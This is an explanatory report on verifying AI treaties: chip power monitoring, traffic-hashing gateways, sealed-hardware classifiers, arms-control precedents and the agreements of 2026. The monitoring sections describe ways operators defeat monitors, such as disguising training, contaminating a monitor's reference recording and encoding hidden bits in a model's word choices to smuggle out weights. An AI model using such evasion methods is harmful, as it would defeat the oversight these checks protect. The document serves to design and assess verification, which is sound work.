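| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip, 10 million readings a second | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip, once a second | 98.2% correct, with false alarms on 3.06% of other work | 43–87% correct |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a whole site | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of five-minute periods caught, but at least 87% of day-long runs |

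The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. In small-scale training, the best way of evading detection by the site meter required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. That might deter a company in a commercial race, but a government with a secret project might accept it.

The three signals also differ in who controls them. The chip's operator controls the software that reads the chip's counters, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings unless the chip's designers prevented it. An inspector can own an outside probe, but somebody has to attach one to each chip and guard it. A site meter is easier to install, since it clamps onto the incoming cable and needs only two readings a second. However, it detects only the rhythm of training, so other equipment with a similar cycle also sets it off. Parshall could distinguish training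 from inference from even further away, on the electricity network outside the site.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss training that is disguised in a way the examples didn't include. To get around this, Scher and Thiergart proposed that the operator declare what a chip will do, and that inspectors record the chip doing it and investigate anything that later looks different.

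*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the first published test of this idea with sensors outside the chip. The test used one H200 GPU, a current probe and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and standing idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including during ordinary training and training disguised in five ways. A program that had learned only from the declared work scored how unusual each five-second stretch was. It raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches scored above a threshold.

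The program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained forbidden training, disguised or not. For a more realistic test, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside a day's declared inference. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of those began. For the remaining 141, the median delay was 3 seconds.

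The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. There were no false alarms in the remaining half hour or so, when the chip was answering requests, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips together, but Kimpson had only one chip and couldn't test this.

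An alarm also shows only that the chip did something its operator hadn't declared, not that anyone trained a model. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions and may have an innocent explanation.

The method's weak point is the reference recording. One part trains the program to recognize declared work, and another sets how much deviation triggers an alarm. If inspectors leave a permitted activity out of both parts, the program raises false alarms and they soon notice the omission. When Kimpson left out idling, the program was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

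However, if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program learns to accept training. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so it appears to work perfectly. Adding a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of the recording was enough to conceal the hardest case. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When idling appeared only in the second part of the recording, the program missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarm.

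Inspectors would therefore have to watch the reference being recorded. The recording would also need to be spread over several days, because a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Afterwards, inspectors could occasionally run known training to check whether the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It would not always have exposed the contaminated monitor, which still flagged ordinary training but missed disguised training.

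Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One caught the disguised training but wrongly flagged every period when the chip was processing prompts. The other made few such mistakes but missed the hardest disguise completely. A classifier fitted in one laboratory may therefore be unreliable on somebody else's chips, which supports making a separate reference for each site. That is practical for a site that runs one approved model all day, but a large provider runs many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record each one.

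### How much work a power meter can miss

Inspectors enforcing a cap on training also need to know how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, so the electricity bill ought to set a limit on the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how loose that limit is. The energy for one operation depends on things the operator chooses, such as how precise the numbers are and where the chip stores them. Suppose the operator declares D operations. Honest work of that kind might take as much as r₁ units of energy per operation or as little as r₂. Let S be the uncertainty about other uses of power, such as cooling, and h the least energy that a hidden operation could take. Then:

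most hidden operations = ((r₁ − r₂) × D + S) / h

If the operator declares 100 operations that could each use between 0.8 and 1 unit, an inspector has to accept a total of up to 100 units. An operator who does the work with 80 units has 20 left over. If S is zero and each hidden operation uses half a unit, those 20 units are enough for 40 hidden operations. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

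On Nvidia's older A100 chip, the most computation an operator could hide in the worst case was 116% of the chip's entire capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip handles less precise numbers faster. It assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, but a schedule the researchers ran on the chip still hid 41% of its capacity. The bound fell to 5.9% when the inspector could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions.

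If the same 5.9% applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share would equal 5,900 chips, enough to pass the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two days. A power meter alone therefore can't enforce a cap that low on a very large site. Re-running the work helps a lot, but re-running inference requires the prompts that users typed.

### Fingerprinting a site's traffic

Taps on the cables between chips could show what job the chips were doing in much more detail than a power meter could. But the taps would also copy whatever passed along the cables, which might include weights, code and users' conversations. The vetted computers that Baker and colleagues propose for checking declarations would therefore also examine these copies.

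Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, presented a different arrangement at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It deals with the traffic between a data centre and the outside world:

1. All traffic passes through a gateway, which computes a short fingerprint, or *hash*, of each batch of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.
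2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure verification site.
4. Computers there repeat the declared job and check that it produces the same answers. Other tests, which the paper leaves to others to design, would decide whether the job was allowed.

The inspector can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in k random checks is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic the site handles.

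The harder problem is deciding who makes the gateway. An American inspector wouldn't trust a Chinese processor to compute the hashes, and a Chinese operator would suspect an American processor of leaking secrets. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. They put passive splitters on the optical fibres, which divide the light so that each side can see what the other's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that the inspector is getting only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the operator hasn't altered them.

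Internet traffic also contains some numbers that have to be unpredictable, and anyone who chose them alone could hide a message in them. The two sides therefore choose them together. Each commits to a random number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them, so neither side can control the result. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule, so nobody can send a message through the timing.

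Some information could still leak, because a model writing an answer often has several acceptable next words, and a dishonest operator could encode information in the choice. Repeating the job catches most of this, but small differences between runs leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Repeating jobs more exactly could shrink this leak. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months, but nobody has yet built and tested one.

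The gateway also doesn't stop hidden computing inside the site. It makes the results difficult to take out, though this hinders the theft of a model more than the leak of a short message. Although the inspector sees only hashes, the operator must keep every request and answer for as long as the agreement requires. OpenAI usually keeps them for at most 30 days. A treaty that required five years would create a vast archive of conversations that thieves or the operator's own government might try to access.

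### Reports signed by the chip itself

Chips could also produce signed records of their own work. The maker gives each chip a secret key that the chip's owner can't read or change. A feature called secure boot lets the chip start up only with approved system software. That software can use the key to sign a record, for example that a certain model came from certain code and data, or that it produced a certain answer. An inspector who verifies the signature knows which chip and software produced the record. Compliance tests could run in a sealed area of the chip and release only a pass or a fail.

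Security features built into a chip could in principle give the most exact account of what it has done, but they rely on hardware held by the person they are supposed to check. Baker and colleagues list many failures of such features, including a 2020 case in which a graduate student broke an Intel security module with a laptop. In 2024, Intel reported 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

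A chip can show roughly where it is without revealing what it is computing. A trusted computer sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of that computer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such computers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

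The same paper rates twenty hardware measures by how ready they are. Some measures appear at more than one level, because a simple version may exist long before a secure one.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' usage records; recognising types of job when the operator cooperates; rough power monitoring; physical inspections |
| Near-term | Recognising disguised jobs; registers of chips; location checks by software |
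| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip; signed reports about a job; proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments have approved it |

The measures a treaty would need most are the least ready. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip meters, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely. If work had started in April 2026, the meters would become common between late 2031 and 2034. When the paper appeared, nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, but later experiments have begun to provide one.

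The hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter it, but altering thousands would be extremely expensive. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find, as with seals on nuclear material. This reasoning works well for large training runs, but not for uses of AI that need only one chip.

### Why a limit on use is different

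Most of these measurements only distinguish types of job, so they can't tell a virology student's question from a poisoner's. The hidden episodes that Kimpson's monitor caught within seconds were training. If the operator had declared that the chip would answer questions, a question that could lead to catastrophe would have counted as declared work.

Physical monitoring isn't guaranteed to keep content private either. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals to recover parts of a model, or reconstructed a user's text by observing which sections of the model were active. A probe for detecting training might therefore pick up more than a treaty's drafters intended. But their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so an agreement could cap the number of readings and keep the raw recordings under seal without hindering inspectors much.

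The distinction between training and inference may become less useful, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If developers compensated for less training by using more computing power for each answer, a site that only ran inference could pose a danger that a ban on training was meant to prevent.

Inspectors could enforce some rules about use without seeing any content. They could check that a site runs only approved models, or that it uses no more than a set number of chips for inference. But enforcing a rule against helping with a biological weapon requires a person or a program to read the request or the answer. Governments can only choose where that monitoring happens and who learns the result.

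### A million false alarms a day

Content monitoring would face the same false-alarm problem as Bostrom's panopticon, because catastrophic requests are presumably very rare. Suppose people send AI models 10 billion requests a day and ten of them are catastrophic. A classifier that catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest would produce:

10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000,000 false alarms a day

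Only about one flag in 100,000 would be correct. The table shows how accurate the classifier would have to be to raise that share. The figures in the last column are based on a reviewer spending five minutes on each flag and working eight hours a day.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,400 |
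| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 104 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 1 in 11 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 1 in 2 | Fewer than 1 |

The volume of requests and the number of catastrophic ones are invented, but any realistic figures lead to a similar problem. It would also be hard to prove that a classifier was accurate enough. To be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was below 1 in 100 million, testers would have to run it on about 300 million requests they knew to be harmless and get no false alarms.

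A second classifier, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, would reduce the burden. If it cleared 99.9% of the false alarms, 1,000 a day would be left. But the two classifiers would tend to make the same mistakes. Both might flag a vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus, for example.

Looking at accounts instead of single requests helps more. If a billion people each send ten requests a day, and false alarms strike at random, about 30 million people would be flagged at least once a month, but only about 4,400 would be flagged three times or more. A plotter who asks for help with a long project would probably be among them. So would many virologists and security testers, because their false alarms aren't random. To count flags per person, the provider has to keep a record of each person's behaviour, so greater accuracy means somewhat less privacy.

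Inspectors looking for forbidden training can follow up an alarm by visiting the site, but following up a suspicious request means investigating a person.

### Classifiers in sealed hardware

Some engineers would let software, but not people, read the requests. They would run both the model and the classifier in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of the hardware that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to look into. As Irregular explains, the hardware isolates the work from the operating system and the cloud company's administrators. It also issues a signed proof of which software is running inside. A user's device can check this proof before sending anything.

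Anthropic describes a design in which a separate server releases decryption keys only to an environment that has been verified as secure. The company may later require a safety classifier's signature before a model can answer.

One company, Tinfoil, already sells a service of this general kind. According to its *Security and Privacy FAQ*, only a violation flag and the conversation's identification number leave the sealed area, attached to the user's account. The conversation itself and the type of violation stay inside. These safeguards cover Tinfoil's chat service but not the interface developers use to connect their own programs, which an attacker with AI agents would probably prefer.

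MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests requiring every inference run to pass through safety filters and audit logs, so that nobody has to monitor users' chats. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk from OpenAI, also argues that such technology can improve both safety and privacy.

This would be better than having employees read conversations, but it is still content monitoring, and it also has the false-alarm problem. If only one flag in 100,000 is correct, a flag without the conversation gives the police almost no reason to suspect anyone. Somebody has to read the conversation to check the flag, and then it is no longer private.

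The sealed classifier would be better used to block the answer without sending a flag for anyone to read. An innocent user would then get one refusal from a false alarm, and a million refusals a day would affect only one request in 10,000. A determined user could rephrase the request and try again, so the sealed area might count refusals and release a flag only after several. The provider could then suspend the account and let the user appeal by choosing to disclose the conversation.

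### Who writes the rules and reads the flags

At present, providers mostly decide what their classifiers look for, and their own staff review the results. Sealed hardware can prove which rule the classifier applied, but it can't show that the rule was a good one. A provider could change a few words in the classifier's instructions to make it look for political opinions instead of weapons.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes giving the monitored party a veto. It and the monitor both sign a plan that sets out what an open-source classifier may look for. The classifier then runs in sealed hardware and ignores anything outside the plan's scope. Both sides must sign again to make any change. This could work well between a provider and a hospital that wants to protect its patients' data, but a member of the public would have little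 power to negotiate and would probably have to sign whatever the provider offered.

Governments could divide the work of checking compliance with a cross-border limit so that no single body sees much. A treaty could name a few forbidden uses, such as help with making a pathogen more contagious. Each country's regulator would approve classifiers for those uses and test them with sample requests. Providers would run the classifiers and keep the flags, and a court could order a provider to open a conversation. Foreign inspectors could verify compliance from signed proof that an approved classifier had checked every request, without seeing any flags or conversations.

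A reader of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* on the internet forum LessWrong begged supporters not to build such systems, because "there's not much distance" between monitoring that preserves privacy and monitoring that destroys it. The signed proof is also only as reliable as the chip that issues it. It may be enough to stop a company from cheating, but a government that controls the building housing the chip and has a good hardware laboratory might be able to forge the proof.

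The arrangement also leaves out open-weight models on home computers, but MIRI's suggestion covers all inference runs. Applied literally, it would require changing home computers to refuse to run a model without an approved classifier, and software would then examine most people's use of AI.

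## Will states accept inspection?

Even a monitor that reveals nothing about users can be installed only if the government allows it. Arms control offers about sixty years of evidence on when governments let inspectors in. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari produced at a two-day research event in April 2026, examines 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. States in two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other. In treaties with many members, an international organisation supplies the inspectors in about 47% of cases, ten times as often as in two-party treaties. Hundreds of states can't easily arrange to inspect one another, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

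The two Cold War rivals accepted some of the closest inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors had the same access to a factory in Utah. The visits ended in 2001, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty, accusing Russia of having since developed a banned missile.

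| Regime | What inspectors check | Who may demand a visit | What stays hidden | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, original form | Declared nuclear material | The IAEA, almost always at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Iraq's bomb programme before 1991 |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Also mines, research, equipment factories and traces of uranium | The IAEA, usually at 24 hours' notice | Industrial secrets; states that haven't joined | No known programme on Iraq's scale |
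| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared weapons and chemical plants | Its own inspectorate; any member, by a challenge | Industrial secrets | Part of Syria's arsenal |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Nobody; members may complain to the Security Council | Everything | A vast Soviet programme |
| Test-ban network | Tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles or gases | Nobody, until the treaty enters into force | Very small or muffled explosions | No known nuclear explosion since 1996 |
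| INF Treaty | Missile factories and bases | Each party, on the other's territory | Sites outside the agreed list | A Russian missile, by the American account |

### Nuclear safeguards and the Iraqi failure

Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, seal containers and leave cameras running. They are trying to detect the removal of enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

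Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared fuel in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country. They discovered that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at secret factories and some at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no right to enter. When one team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away, Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

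The inspectors had verified Iraq's declaration, but it left out the bomb programme. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared sites from searching for hidden ones, and nobody had done that search in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an AI treaty to fail first at finding hidden sites as well.

The IAEA's members took six years to agree on a remedy, the Additional Protocol of 1997. It obliges a state that joins to report its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel and its factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to collect particles of uranium, which may survive years of cleaning. Joining is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but Brazil has not, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

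Brazil also tested how far a state can protect a trade secret. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying the machines contained Brazilian technology that foreigners might copy. The IAEA eventually accepted an arrangement in which inspectors checked the pipes and the material going in and out without a full view of the centrifuges. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed applies the same principle to data centres, using hashes of the traffic for the checks.

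AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and easy to count, which helps inspectors. But physics fixes the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold for inspection, and member states would have to agree each time to inspections of smaller sites. A finished training run also leaves no physical trace comparable to uranium dust. If the operator deletes the logs and moves the weights, an inspector who arrives a month later may find only idle chips.

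### Chemical plants and a challenge that nobody makes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match for AI on ownership, since private companies run most of the plants it covers. Many of their products have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The chemical inspectors' job is therefore harder than Andersson Sundén and colleagues make it sound when they contrast AI chips with sarin, which has no civilian use.

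The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. They make about 240 industry visits in a normal year, and roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. At that rate, an average plant would wait about twenty years for a visit, although inspectors visit plants that handle the riskiest chemicals much more often.

Chemical companies helped negotiate these rules and largely supported them. Under a procedure called *managed access*, a company can cover equipment or remove papers if it satisfies the inspectors in another way. The OPCW's portable chemical analyser can run in a "blinded" mode, in which it reports only whether a sample contains a chemical on the treaty's lists. An inspector can therefore check a tank for nerve agent without learning the company's recipe. AI developers also want to keep their methods secret, and the secure computers that Baker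 and colleagues propose would give similar pass-or-fail answers. However, the AI tests are much less mature, because nobody has a test for a dangerous model that is as settled as checking a sample for a nerve agent's known formula.

Any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. This is much stronger than the procedure in the MIRI draft, under which the United States or China could block a visit by withholding agreement. Yet in nearly thirty years no state has requested a challenge inspection.

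Syria gave other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention good reason to request a challenge inspection. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after joining. Other members relied on requests for clarification and special fact-finding missions instead of a challenge inspection. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW, which implements the convention, learned of more than 100 sites that might have belonged to the programme, several times as many as Syria had declared.

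An accuser risks revealing its sources, provoking a counter-accusation and looking foolish if inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states don't challenge a suspect that has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia. A state that has agreed to inspections can also limit that agreement in its own law. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the convention contains no such exception.

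### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Members also promise to exchange information about their high-security laboratories each year, but many don't.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. Western governments learned most of what they knew about the programme from scientists who defected. This supports Baker and colleagues' emphasis on whistleblowers, but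 the first senior defector did not leave until 1989, which shows how long a state can keep a large workforce quiet.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would endanger secrets in biodefence and the drug industry. Both objections can be true of the same inspection, because a small laboratory can switch between legal and illegal work in hours, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference would also see the laboratory's secrets.

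Limits on AI use most resemble the biological case, because a forbidden request looks the same from outside as a permitted one. AI use is easier to check than biology in one respect, because a provider's logs can show afterwards what its customers asked.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments that couldn't agree on inspection have sometimes narrowed what a treaty forbids. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments of that time couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying the ban required on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Soviet officials regarded the inspectors as likely spies.

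Neither side's firm position had a decisive basis in arithmetic. Suppose instruments leave 100 unexplained tremors a year, and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three tremors at random have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits raise the chance to 31%. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but no calculation could show that seven visits were enough and three were not. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

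The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other states could detect from outside. It left out underground tests. Radioactive fallout fell sharply, but the nuclear powers moved their tests below ground, carried out well over a thousand more and went on improving their weapons.

Governments could narrow an AI agreement in the same way, banning only training runs that need a site large enough for satellites to spot and leaving smaller runs and all inference unrestricted. Developers would then have a reason to spread training across small sites or to use more computing power on each answer. Such a treaty could still slow the development of the most advanced models, as the 1963 treaty reduced fallout, but it would do little to restrict a lone user with a copy of the weights.

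What outsiders can check can change, however. Seismology improved, and by 1996 most governments were ready to ban underground tests as well. India blocked the final text, which needed everyone's agreement. Australia then took the draft directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* offers this move as a model for AI negotiations. The treaty still isn't in force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so.

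The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works even though the treaty is not in force and nobody can yet request its on-site inspections. The design includes 337 facilities, 21 of them in Australia. Most are running, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Many governments have therefore accepted permanent sensors on their soil, with the data going to every member. An AI network would need deeper access, because a training run sends no signal across borders comparable to the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion. The most informative sensors would have to sit inside the data centre or on its power supply.

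### How access can prevent an agreement

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who ask why arms control is so rare. Each state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the inspecting state could exploit in a war.

Under the earlier condition for cheating, inspectors need at least a 50% chance of detecting a government that would gain as much from cheating successfully as it would lose from being caught. Suppose each government values the treaty at 4 units. Satellites and power records would expose secrets worth only 1 unit, but they would detect 30% of violations, which is below the threshold. Resident inspectors would detect 70%, but they would expose secrets worth 6 units, more than the treaty itself. Neither method makes an agreement possible, even though both governments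 want one.

A device that cut the exposure from 6 units to 3 without weakening detection would change the result. That possibility is the best argument for funding the sealed hardware and hash-only gateways that engineers have proposed. Daley warns that the gain may not last, because analysts using AI can infer more and more from the same records. A power trace that once showed only that a site was training a model might later reveal something about the training method. Officials would then want to withhold data, rivals would be less certain of compliance, and opponents at home would demand more intrusive checks.

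Daley examines a modest bargain in which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a set size, and a joint secretariat would check chip records. Each would gain warning of what the other was building, and neither would have to stop. Daley thinks this is plausible only if both expect a small lead to be temporary. If a government believed that the first country to reach a certain level would dominate permanently, it would have little reason to warn its rival. Nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides knowing they could destroy each other, and AI may offer no such balance.

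### The Uppsala proposal for an inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues start from the assumption that states have already agreed on a treaty, and ask what inspectors it would need. They don't want to give the task to the IAEA. They propose a new organisation that would deal with companies as the OPCW does and rely on continuous monitoring as the test-ban network does. It would have three parts:

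- A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and patterns in the use of cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked.
- Certain anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state had to accuse another.

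The automatic trigger directly addresses the problem of the unused challenge procedure. States would still argue about where to set the trigger, but they would do so before anyone was under suspicion. It would also have to be very accurate. If monitors covered 1,000 large sites, one false alarm per site each year would lead to 1,000 unnecessary visits a year, and one per site each week would lead to 52,000. By comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities of all kinds a year and covers more than 1,300 facilities.

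Patterns in cloud use are more sensitive than power readings, and tracking them can go beyond monitoring a facility. If detailed enough, they could reveal which customers used a model and when, even if nobody reads the requests.

The plan would also be hard to staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years. AI inspectors would have to keep changing what evidence they look for, because AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. By contrast, the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work.

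Countries without leading AI companies could supply some of the inspectors. The Lowy Institute argues that Australia would be a credible contributor because it has no such companies to protect and no advanced AI programme that could benefit from stolen secrets. It concedes that China wouldn't see an American ally as neutral. It also suggests funding trials of monitoring equipment in Australian data centres. These trials wouldn't need a treaty, and they would give negotiators equipment they had already seen work.

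### What governments had agreed on AI by December 2026

None of the year's agreements lets one government, or an international body, check another government's AI.

| Agreement or proposal, 2026 | Who supports it | Main content | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing, incident reports, and a possible international institution | None yet; the institution would "enable verification" |
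| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | United States and China | Talks about risks; warnings of AI incidents | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | At first, 6 countries and 10 companies | Shared testing methods, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms | Independent testing of some models; no checks on states |
| Understanding on military AI, November | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions | None |
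| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | A summit hosted by Barbados and the UN | More investment in poorer countries' AI capacity | None reported |
| Framework for managing AI risks, 23 November | UN Secretary-General António Guterres | Common safety measures, testing and transparency | Independent oversight, with powers still undefined |

The United States and China matter most, and they have promised the least. After their Washington summit in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed AI seventh of the eight outcomes. The governments agreed to exchange views in a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".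 Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the U.S. and Chinese leaders reached no formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident with one of its models. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff a channel for these warnings or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither would have an agreed way to check a warning or to learn of an incident that the other kept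 quiet. Still, even an unverifiable warning about an AI agent loose on the internet could be useful, because companies could look for signs of the agent on their own networks.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent announced this in a television interview quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major operations only, which is a much smaller promise. Udinmwen observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a similar statement about decisions to use nuclear weapons, also without any means of checking compliance.

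An inspector would probably have little to check, because a drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and an army could write false records afterwards. The promise may hold even without inspection, because neither leader wants to lose control of his own weapons.

The Paris Call comes closer to verification because it includes companies. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to have mechanisms to shut down models under their control. They also acknowledge the danger of people stripping safeguards from open-weight models, as the hacker in Taiwan did. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, one of the few methods in Baker and colleagues' scheme that needs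 no new technology. But developers can decide what is appropriate, and national authorities would provide the oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

Governments published different wordings of the same declaration. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas where signatories want quick results. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The difference has no legal effect, since no version specifies who would verify what.

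Support has grown since the signing. President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit two weeks later that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants countries to make access to their markets conditional on accepting the principles. The lists that the Dutch and Canadian governments published do not include the United States, China, Google or Meta.

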